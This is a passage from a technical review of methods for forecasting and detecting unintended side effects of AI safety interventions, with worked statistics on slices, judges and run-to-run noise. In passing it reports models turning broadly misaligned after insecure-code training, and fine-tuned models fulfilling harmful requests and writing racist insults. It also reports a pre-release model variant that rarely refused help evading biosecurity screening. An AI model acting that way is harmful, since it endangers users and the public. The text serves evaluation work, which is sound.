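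The most influential examples differed between models, so a list made for one model may not suit another. The method also needs a model that has already become misaligned, so it can help repair a dataset after a bad training run but can't predict the first bad run.

Developers might also use forecasts to filter training data, removing whatever is rated as risky. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predicting broad misalignment from training data, reports that this filtering often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions. The benefit was unclear when the researchers tested how the models actually behaved.

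### Probing the untrained model with the data

If developers have access to a model's activations, they can use them to help predict how training will change its behavior. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the training examples through the model without updating its weights. At each layer, they average the last-token activations across all examples to summarize the dataset. They then steer the model with a scaled version of this average, rather than a direction for a known behavior, while it answers test questions. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior being tested.

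The researchers tried this on datasets that made models prefer a particular animal, place or politician without mentioning it. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o reading the data detected any of these preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favorite, in percent.

| Favorite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
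| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of an 89-point increase. In another model, Qwen2.5 32B, the method predicted that 23.2 percent of answers would name the panda, and 63.4 percent did. A developer who would accept a preference rate of 25 percent but not 60 would have approved that dataset based on the forecast.

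The method predicted that the model would name New York City more often, but the rate fell. The control model, trained on normal data with no hidden preference, named New York only 0.8 percent of the time, which suggests that nearly all of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. The rate with the biased data was 2.6 points higher than the control's, so the method may have correctly predicted the direction of the data's own effect. It still failed to predict the fall that users would have seen.

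The published accuracy is probably also too favorable, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths a from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't choose the strength this way, because they don't know the outcome. The forecast depends heavily on this choice. For Reagan, with a summary made from 128 examples, the forecast was 18.2 percent at a strength of 1, 20.0 percent at 2 and 11.6 percent at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense.

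The results on safety are weaker than those on favorites. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of the test prompts. The researchers fine-tuned it on four datasets with no harmful requests:

| Training data | Unsafe answers after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some on safety | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions, none on safety | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
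| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four forecasts correctly predicted an increase, and the method identified the riskier dataset in both the instruction pair and the coding pair. But it rated both instruction datasets as riskier than both coding datasets, when the reverse was true. Its average error was 4.0 points, hardly better than the 4.2 points from predicting no change.

The method is faster than training. On one GPU, it took about 450 seconds for Qwen3 14B, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for training, and about 700 seconds for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 5,643 to 7,371. That is 73 to 90 percent less time, but the longest of these training runs lasted only about two hours, so a developer might as well train the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for large training runs, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on them.

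### Comparing how a model represents values

Some developers know which trait they want to strengthen before they have any training data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict how training a model on one value, such as honesty, would affect its other values. Their study is closer to safety training than the other forecasting studies because they took their 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models.

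They first measured the true effects. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 of the values. They did this separately with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, and then tested each trained model on all 66. The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, such as keeping a secret or telling the truth. Let a be the model's score for following value v₂ before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on v₁. The effect is

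G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)  if the score rises

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a  if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.60 on privacy, and training on honesty raises this to 0.70. The training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, and G is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. Unlike the shift Δ, G measures the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Calculating G for every pair gives a table with 49 rows and 66 columns for each model and training method.

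Each scenario sets two values against each other, so a model can usually follow one only by giving up the other. The table therefore shows changes in a model's priorities, but it would largely miss training that made the model better or worse at following all its values.

To forecast the table without training, Liu and colleagues had each base model write answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, then derived a direction for the value from the two sets. The forecast for a pair of values is the cosine between their directions. The best methods based on activations had a correlation of 0.45 with the true effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05, while comparing the texts of the example answers with the same kind of text model gave a much better forecast. Examples of behavior are therefore a better guide than definitions for a developer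 who wants to know whether two values will interact.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. Liu and colleagues estimate that no symmetric measure, such as a cosine, could exceed a correlation of about 0.89 on this task. That ceiling makes the effects look more symmetric than they are, because it would still be about 0.71 if the effect of one value on another were unrelated to the reverse effect. The 0.89 ceiling implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between an effect and its reverse, so a forecast that allowed the two directions to differ could do better.

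The directions also helped predict how well a model would stick to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then tested each model after inserting a contrary answer into the conversation. Models trained on sets with more similar directions stuck to their values better (a correlation of 0.43), while the similarity of the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this. A developer could use the similarity of the directions to compare drafts of a constitution before training on any of them.

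### Tables of steering side effects

Researchers can use steering to measure side effects without training. Ong and colleagues built a table for each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each row is a steered behavior, each column is one of 67 measured behaviors, and each entry is the resulting change in the measured behavior's score, which a judge model gives on a scale of 1 to 4.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs had a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. One pattern, in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the tables. A developer who sees many behaviors change at once should therefore first check whether the answers have become more elaborate.

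The asymmetry mentioned earlier can make a forecast wrong about the direction of a change. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between a behavior's direction and the refusal direction also did not predict the effect on refusals. These results don't support treating a small cosine as a sign that steering is safe, as developers sometimes do.

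Building such a table takes about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues also developed a forecast that needs only 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. From these they learn a map W, which predicts how activations at one layer turn into activations a few layers later, and a probe rⱼ, which recognizes behavior j at the later layer. If vᵢ is the direction for the steered behavior, the forecast is

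effect of i on j ≈ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The map carries the push forward through the model, and the probe measures how much the result resembles behavior j. The two behaviors play different roles, so swapping them can change the forecast, whereas it can't change a cosine similarity.

For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always choosing the more common direction. It predicted size less well. Looking up which behaviors had been most sensitive in earlier steering experiments identified the largest effects more accurately. Copying the row for the most similar behavior already in the table also predicted the effects of steering a new behavior better than the method did. A developer who often steers the same model might therefore find the full table worth building.

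These tables depend on a judge model's scores. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when people rated answers for 15 of the main behaviors, their ratings matched the first judge's ordering on only four. The tables also describe the effects of steering, and nobody has tested how well they predict the effects of training on the same behaviors.

### Using a forecast to choose tests

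A weak forecast can still save a good deal of testing. Suppose a developer ranks all the values that training might weaken, using forecasts that have a correlation of 0.45 with the true effects, and tests only the top tenth. If the forecasts and the true effects both follow a bell curve, this would find about 30 percent of the values in the worst-affected tenth, three times as many as testing at random. Testing the top half would find about 80 percent. The forecast is therefore reasonable for deciding which values to test first, but unreliable for deciding which to skip.

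Training a small model on the new data first may predict side effects better than any of these methods. Ye and colleagues found that 82 percent of the side effects in their 1.7-billion-parameter model also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. But a trial run can miss effects that appear only in stronger models. Training on insecure code had almost no broad effect on the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a trial run on one of those would not have predicted the effect on GPT-4.1.

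None of the four main studies predicts a shift for a particular slice, such as answers in Swahili or answers to speakers of a dialect. Their forecasts also rank effects, or predict their direction, better than they predict their size, much like the forecasts of unlearning damage described earlier. So a developer can't yet use them to show that an intervention will stay within a set limit, such as a 2-point rise in false refusals. The forecasts also don't cover shifts that appear only after later training.

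Most of these methods also need a list of behaviors to check, so they can forecast a change in a model's view of animals only if somebody thinks to include it. Developers can avoid this problem by asking a language model to read the data and name possible side effects. When Ye and colleagues asked a model for four guesses per dataset without giving it any options, at least one guess fully or partly matched the selected behavior for about 81 percent of the datasets. Developers could add such guesses to their list of tests with almost no extra work.

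## Finding collateral shifts before release

Developers can look for collateral shifts by testing slices they chose in advance, by having a language model search for differences between the old and new models, or by comparing the two models' activations. Slice tests are the best way to measure a shift somebody has thought of, but detecting a small one takes thousands of prompts. The other two methods can find shifts nobody has thought of, but researchers have tried them on real interventions only in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the search in particular is likely to miss small shifts.

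### Choosing slices

Developers should choose what to test first based on the intervention. After data filtering, they should test harmless subjects that share vocabulary with the filtered text; after refusal training, harmless prompts worded like the harmful training requests; and after unlearning, subjects close to the forget set. They should run these tests in every language the product supports.

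A shift can affect just one combination of language and topic, and ten languages and twelve topics make 120 combinations. Suppose training raises the false refusal rate by 12 percentage points on medical questions in Swahili and nowhere else. If the topics and languages are equally common, the average rate rises by 1 point for Swahili and 1.2 points for medical questions. A developer who tested languages and topics separately could easily mistake both increases for chance. Testing all 120 combinations may cost too much, so developers should at least test the ones where a false refusal would do the most harm.

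Every slice also needs the same kind of prompts. A model's false-refusal rate can differ greatly between benchmarks, as it did for Apertus, so a developer who used one benchmark for English and another for Swahili would mostly be measuring the difference between the benchmarks.

### Writing matched prompts

To find out whether an attribute matters, developers need prompts that differ in that attribute and in nothing else. They can take one request, such as whether a medicine is safe with grapefruit, and write versions of it in Swahili, in Singlish, or from a user who mentions going to a mosque. Both models then answer every version. For request i in versions A and B, the difference between the two shifts is

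dᵢ = [R_new(i, A) − R_old(i, A)] − [R_new(i, B) − R_old(i, B)]

where R is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The average of d over all requests estimates Δ(A) − Δ(B). Since both versions contain the same request, a difficult topic can't make one slice look worse than the other.

Changing only one attribute of a prompt is hard. Adding a self-description also makes the prompt longer and may suggest that the user thinks the description is relevant to the answer. "I am a Muslim man" should therefore be compared with "I am a Christian man" or even "I am a left-handed man", not with a prompt that has no self-description. For dialects, fluent speakers should write the prompts, because swapping a few words produces text that nobody would write.

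Developers should vary the wording too, but rewordings are a poor substitute for new requests. If each request has m wordings and the results for two wordings of the same request have a correlation of c, then n prompts are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1) c]

independent ones. With 75 requests in 20 wordings each and a correlation of 0.3, a developer has 1,500 prompts, but they are worth only about 220.

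People who speak the language need to check that each translation is accurate and that the request is still harmless. For example, native speakers found wrong group names in Zhang and colleagues' Swahili prompts. Translating a prompt back into English catches some mistakes, but a system that confuses two words may confuse them in both directions.

Both models receive the same faulty translation, so it usually won't create a false shift and is more likely to hide a real one. If 20 percent of the prompts are too garbled to show any change, a true shift of 2 points measures as 1.6, and the developer needs about 56 percent more prompts to detect it.

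### Checking the judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers usually have another language model decide which ones are refusals. This judge may make more mistakes in some dialects or languages than in others. Let p be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

measured rate = s p + f (1 − p)

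Suppose a model refuses 3 percent of prompts in both English and Swahili, and the judge detects 95 percent of refusals in both. If the judge also mislabels 1 percent of non-refusals as refusals in English and 3 percent in Swahili, the measured refusal rates are 3.8 and 5.8 percent, a 2-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

Comparing the same slice before and after training is much safer. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured shift is (s − f) times the true one, so the errors make the shift look slightly smaller but can't create one. But the rates may change if safety training teaches a model to mention risks before it answers. The judge may then start to mistake those answers for refusals, and may do so more often in Swahili.

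People who speak the language or dialect should therefore label a sample of answers from both models in each slice. If f is around 2 percent, estimating it to within 1 point takes about 750 answers that people have labeled as non-refusals. A quicker check is for people to read only the answers that the judge calls refusals, which is about 75 answers if the rate is 5 percent and the slice has 1,500 prompts. They still need to read a random sample of the other answers to find refusals that the judge missed. Developers can also give the judge the same answer in two languages and see whether its verdict changes.

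### How many prompts a slice needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in the refusal rate from p₁ = 3 percent to p₂ = 5 percent. The number of prompts needed for each model is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should catch a real rise. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the rise (the test's power), they are 1.96 and 0.84. This gives

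n = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

With only 200 prompts, the developer would miss the same rise about five times in six.

Testing many slices raises the required sample size further. If a developer tests 40 slices at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, it will get two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87 percent if the slices are independent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of slices. The developer then tests each slice at the 0.125 percent level, which raises z₁ to 3.23 and n to about 3,200.

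| Refusal rate, before → after | Prompts, one slice tested | Prompts per slice, 40 slices tested |
|---|---|---|
| 3% → 4% | 5,300 | 11,200 |
| 3% → 5% | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| 3% → 10% | 190 | 400 |

For the middle row, testing two models on 40 slices takes about 256,000 answers. A large company could generate that many, but writing and checking 3,200 prompts in each of 40 languages is a lot of work. Large shifts take far fewer prompts to find. A few dozen would have been enough to detect the 45-point rise in Olmo's false refusals in Swahili.

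The formula usually overestimates how many prompts are needed because it treats the two models' answers as independent, even though both models answer the same prompts and tend to refuse the same ones. If training adds refusals without removing any, about 400 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 3 to 5 percent in a single slice. More prompts are needed if answers vary a lot between runs.

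Detecting an uneven shift takes more prompts, because the developer has to compare four rates instead of two. If both slices start at 3 percent and only one rises to 5 percent, the test needs about 2,600 prompts per slice for each model. This again assumes that the answers are independent.

A developer who can't run a full test on every slice can start with a few hundred prompts per slice, then run the full test on the slices that look worst. The full test needs new prompts, because the developer picked those slices for their bad results on the first set, and those results probably exaggerate the shifts. The first stage will also miss many of the small shifts.

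### Searching for differences nobody listed

Slice tests can't find a shift that nobody thought to test for. Pope and colleagues built an automated search for such shifts, which works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a prompt bank into groups of related prompts. If the bank has no categories of its own, an algorithm groups the prompts by topic.
2. The old and new models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
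3. The researchers set aside some of the prompts in each group. From the rest, a strong language model (GPT-5) reads 20 answers by each model and describes the difference in at most 100 words. This description is the hypothesis for that group.
4. A cheaper model reads the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that the researchers set aside, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model.
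5. A statistical test checks whether the old model's answers really do get higher ratings. The researchers accept only the hypotheses that pass after a correction for the number tested.
6. GPT-5 reads the accepted hypotheses and summarizes the themes that recur.

Step 4 protects against a plausible hypothesis that fits only the 20 pairs of answers it came from. It produces an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the old model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the new model. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis doesn't help tell the models apart, and 1 means it always separates them.

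The correction in step 5 controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The researchers sort the M hypotheses by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the hypothesis were useless. They find the last one in the list that satisfies

p-value of hypothesis i ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

and accept it along with every hypothesis above it. With 50 hypotheses, the first must have a p-value of at most 0.001, but the tenth needs only 0.01. This is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, which would require 0.001 of all of them. The price is that about 5 percent of the accepted hypotheses may be false, which is acceptable for a list of leads but not for a final verdict on a model.

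To test the search, Pope and colleagues planted differences for it to find. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the planted persona, and on average 65 percent of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. The rest mostly described related but vaguer traits.

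This is an easy test, because an instruction to play a character can affect nearly every answer. The researchers also chose personas that are obvious in open-ended text, and they counted a run as a success if any one of the 35 groups revealed the persona. The average AUC was 0.94, well above anything they found in real interventions. So the search can find large, widespread differences, but this experiment gives little evidence about whether it can find subtle ones.

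### Three audits

Pope and colleagues then audited three real changes to models:

- **Reasoning distillation:** DeepSeek had trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on reasoning written by its own R1 model.
- **Knowledge editing:** the researchers changed 10 facts in Llama 3 8B by directly altering its weights.
- **Unlearning:** other researchers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three banks: Persona, BOLD and TruthfulQA. Persona has statements a model might agree with, in 135 categories, and BOLD has the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. The table shows the number of accepted hypotheses for each bank, averaged over three runs. The paper's running text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts.

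| Change | Answers rated per hypothesis | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model stayed on topic better and rejected harm more consistently. It also described itself as an AI without goals or feelings, while the base model sometimes played characters who wanted power. The training on reasoning traces was not intended to produce these changes. Pope and colleagues suggest that R1 passed on some of the effects of its own training on human feedback, which would make this a welcome collateral shift.

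Knowledge editing gives the best example of a shift that nobody would have listed in advance. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also endorsed dominance more often and justified harm more readily. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the Persona statements showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these shifts.

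The unlearned model left blanks when it completed sentences about people, gave vague answers, and assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644. None of the 135 hypotheses from the Persona prompts was confirmed, but about 10 of the 50 from BOLD were. The prompt bank therefore determines what the search can find, and a developer who used only the Persona prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

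Pope and colleagues infer from the lack of accepted hypotheses on Persona that unlearning avoided large effects on values and personality. That is reasonable for large effects, since this audit had the most ratings per hypothesis. But with 135 hypotheses and 400 ratings each, the first hypothesis to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60, and the accepted BOLD hypotheses averaged 0.59. The search would probably have missed a change of that size in a single Persona category.

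They also read the table as showing that distillation changed its model more than editing did. The counts are weak evidence for this because the number of ratings differed, and on BOLD, editing produced more accepted hypotheses than distillation did.

### What the search would miss

The search is much better at finding changes that affect many answers than changes that affect a few. Suppose the only difference is that the new model refuses more often, and the rating model recognizes every refusal. Then the AUC is

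½ + ½ (p₂ − p₁)

With 400 ratings, the search has almost no chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 3 to 5 percent, which gives an AUC of 0.51. It would very likely detect a rise as large as Olmo's in Swahili, which gives an AUC of 0.72, but only if the prompt bank had a group of Swahili prompts, and all three banks are in English.

Adding Swahili or dialect prompts to the bank may not be enough, because the algorithm groups prompts by topic and could scatter one dialect's prompts across many groups. Developers can avoid this by making each slice its own group, as Pope and colleagues did with the Persona categories. The search may also miss a change in how politely a model addresses some users, because GPT-5 is instructed to focus on content more than style.

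A hypothesis can be accepted even if parts of it are wrong. For example, one hypothesis from the distillation audit combines step-by-step reasoning, statements about being an AI, and a tendency to avoid problematic claims. The rating model could distinguish the two models by their step-by-step reasoning alone, so the hypothesis would pass even if the other two parts were wrong. Developers should therefore turn each part of a hypothesis into a slice test with new prompts.

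Writing and testing a hypothesis costs about 9 cents, so 200 of them cost about $18, plus the cost of generating the answers. That is low enough to justify running such a search on every release. It should be paired with a search for the worst failures, like the one Ko and colleagues ran on unlearned models, because Pope and colleagues sample typical answers and can miss rare ones.

### Comparing the models' internals

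Instead of comparing answers, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare what two models compute while they read the same text. Their method, MNEME, needs access to both models' activations but not to the training data. It uses a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features. If a and a′ are the old and new models' activations at the same layer, then

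z = the largest entries of E(a, a′)

a ≈ z D

a′ ≈ z D′

The encoder E turns the two activations into a single list z of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Each feature has one row in D and one in D′, which give its direction in the old and new models. The crosscoder learns E, D and D′ by minimizing the error in reconstructing both activations. If a feature's row is long in D and close to zero in D′, the old model uses the feature and the new one hardly does, so training has suppressed it.

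Kassem and colleagues trained crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat, which gave roughly 100,000 features per pair of models. They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe what a feature's most strongly activating passages had in common, and a language model to reduce each description to a subject such as "religion". The result is a list of subjects in which the new model may have changed.

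The researchers tested this method on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after using RMU to remove knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They scored it by checking whether the subjects it identified matched the MMLU subjects that unlearning had affected. The results text gives accuracies of 96, 98 and 92 percent for the three models, compared with 47 percent for random guessing. The abstract gives "up to 95%", which is lower than two of those figures.

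To judge such a method, a developer needs to know not only its accuracy but also its precision, the share of warnings that are right, and its recall, the share of affected subjects that it finds. The paper gives neither precision nor recall for unlearning. It does give them for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code, where the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Precision was 91.5 percent and recall was 63 percent.

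The method's accuracy in that test was 92.2 percent, and it looks better by that measure than by recall. If all three figures describe the same subjects, only about 18 percent of them were affected, so a method that never gave a warning would have been about 82 percent accurate.

The comparison with simpler methods is also hard to trust. In the same test, random guessing has 100 percent precision, which is possible only if every subject was affected. That contradicts MNEME's own figures, so the paper seems to have scored the methods differently.

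MNEME also found features linked to harmful behavior in the insecure-code model, though the paper reports its accuracy as 68.2 percent in the results and 50 percent in the introduction. After ordinary instruction training weakened a model's safety, MNEME reached 92.9 percent, while GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent by guessing what the training would change. Comparing internals is therefore a promising way to find leads, but these results don't show that it works better than asking a good language model to guess.

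With this method, nobody has to write a prompt that triggers the changed behavior, but the sampled text still has to cover the subject. In the collections that Deas and colleagues examined, African American Language is so rare that a random sample of 200 million tokens might contain fewer than 400,000 tokens of it. A developer worried about a dialect or a rare language should add much more of it to the sample. Kassem and colleagues also point out that a changed feature is only a correlation and doesn't prove that the intervention caused a change in behavior.

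### What developers report

Developers' system cards for new models include some slice results, mostly by topic. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers tests of harmful and harmless requests, political even-handedness, and stereotypes about social groups. Anthropic also uses two benchmarks to test knowledge in many languages and acknowledges that "Output quality varies by language". Knowledge tests can't replace refusal tests, because a model may know as much in Hindi as in English and still refuse more harmless requests in Hindi. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November card for the 5.2 models again has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness.

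The September card's summary compares Mythos 5.1 mainly with earlier Claude models. Customers can see from this what will change when they upgrade, but the comparison mixes the effects of safety training with those of everything else that changed. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards, and it gives some outside testers versions without harmlessness training. These versions are close to the untreated model needed to compute Δ(g), so evaluating them on the same slices would be a much better way to find collateral shifts.

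OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes refusals of harmless requests in a single chart, in which Astra refuses them less often than its predecessors. OpenAI ran these tests without its external filters, so the results reflect the model's own behavior. The card also notes that the prompts are deliberately difficult and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

People under 18 are the only group of users with their own results in that part of the card. In OpenAI's contents list, no heading in the first nine chapters mentions languages, dialects or demographic bias. The headings on safe answers in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, also mention only one group of users, those under 18.

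A low overall trigger rate can hide near-total refusal in particular subjects. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right. If these subjects make up 3 percent of sessions, the safeguards can block every one of those sessions and still trigger in only 3 percent of sessions overall.

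Test scores depended on how testers treated the filters, which pass blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, in which Opus 4.8 had handled about 8 percent of the tasks. Blended scores are useful to customers, but they don't show how much the safeguards reduce performance.

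Anthropic has since published a more informative comparison. Its benchmark table for the 5.1 models lists the same weights under two levels of safeguards, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is 5.1 points lower under the stricter level. Because the weights are identical, training can't explain the gap. Developers could publish a similar table with one column for the model before safety training and one for the model after.

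Testing one topic separately led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks, received early access to the model on October 26. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. When on, the filters blocked these requests, so a test of the complete product would have missed the problem.

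Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to jailbreak. SecureBio received the updated configurations on November 6, and OpenAI released the models 11 days later. Late changes like these are safety interventions too, and they can increase false refusals of harmless questions about biology or in languages that nobody has retested. A developer who changes refusals this close to a release should rerun at least the tests for harmless biology questions and for those languages on the final model.

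## Telling a collateral shift from the intended effect and from noise

A difference between two models is a collateral shift only if it is not due to chance, the safety ingredient caused it, and it lies outside the target. Few of the studies described so far establish all three conditions. Developers need repeated training runs to rule out chance, a control model to identify the cause, and a target written before testing to tell whether they intended the change.

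### Noise between training runs

A test score can move by chance because of which questions are in the test, and because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and finds that comparing two models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Using more prompts also helps, but it doesn't remove differences caused by randomness in training. Two models trained with the same recipe can behave differently if they have different seeds, which are numbers that set such things as the order of the training examples.

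In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much results vary between random seeds after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeated every run with five seeds, and recorded the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, though some of the difference may come from randomness in the answers.

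Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, and varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model refused and criticized the user on one attempt and wrote racist remarks on another.

With every seed, fine-tuning made both models much more willing to help with harmful requests, so a single run would have been enough to detect that effect, though not to measure it. A single run is less reliable for detecting smaller effects. For example, Llama's average score rose when the researchers made its answers more random, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded that it fell.

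Larger models have the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models of 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training sets to explain small differences in accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

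They calculated they would need about 11 runs per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. These figures are rough because they rest on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. The true value could plausibly be as low as 2.3, in which case three runs per version would be enough to detect the larger effect. The scores also look more like the result of an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The weak model did much worse on logic questions, and in 41 percent of cases it left out the answer line the prompt asked for, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two.

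All three models reasoned in Greek, so the seed affected accuracy but not the choice of language. Developers should therefore estimate the noise separately for each behavior they test. The noise is sometimes small, as in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which reports very similar results from five repeated runs, though for only one setting of one model.

### How many runs a shift needs

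Suppose a developer trains r models with the safety data and r without it, and compares the two averages. The variance of the difference is

(2 / r) × (σ_run² + σ_test²)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_test is the error from testing one model. More prompts reduce only σ_test.

In the earlier example of false refusals rising from 3 to 5 percent, 1,500 prompts per model were enough to detect the rise, and σ_test was about 0.5 points. That calculation ignored noise between runs. If σ_run is 1 point, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a 2-point rise could easily be chance. For the same 80 percent chance of detecting it, the developer needs

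r ≈ 7.85 × 2 × (1² + 0.5²) / 2² ≈ 5

runs of each version, or slightly more because the noise itself has to be estimated. Even with unlimited prompts, the developer would still need four.

This applies to claims about what an intervention does. A company about to release one particular model also needs to know how that model behaves, and it can ignore σ_run when measuring that. If the model refuses more harmless questions in Swahili, its users will get those refusals even if the cause was an unlucky seed. The company does need to know the cause before choosing a remedy. If the problem came from the seed, retraining with another seed might fix it, but removing safety data won't reliably do so.

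Few developers can afford to train their largest model five times. They can instead estimate the noise by repeating only the last stage of training, or by repeating the whole experiment on a smaller model. A weaker check, which requires no retraining, is to generate new answers from the same trained model. *SHARD* (2026) did this five times for 50 prompts because retraining every model was too expensive, and it acknowledges that this does not replace repeated training.

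### Comparisons that can identify the cause

A difference that persists across repeated runs may still have a cause other than safety training. *Rewriting History* (2025) defines the causal effect of training data as the change in behavior after a controlled change to that data. Most comparisons are between models that differ by much more than such a change.

Comparing finished models from different companies is the weakest kind of evidence, because the models differ in pretraining data, design and every later stage. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that models with the same base had more similar cognitive biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 biases,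 such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question. On a measure where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by data scored 0.03.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But both scores are low, and the two base models also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text may not be the main reason. Still, a researcher who compared one company's OLMo-based assistant with another's T5-based one could easily blame fine-tuning for a difference that already existed between the base models.

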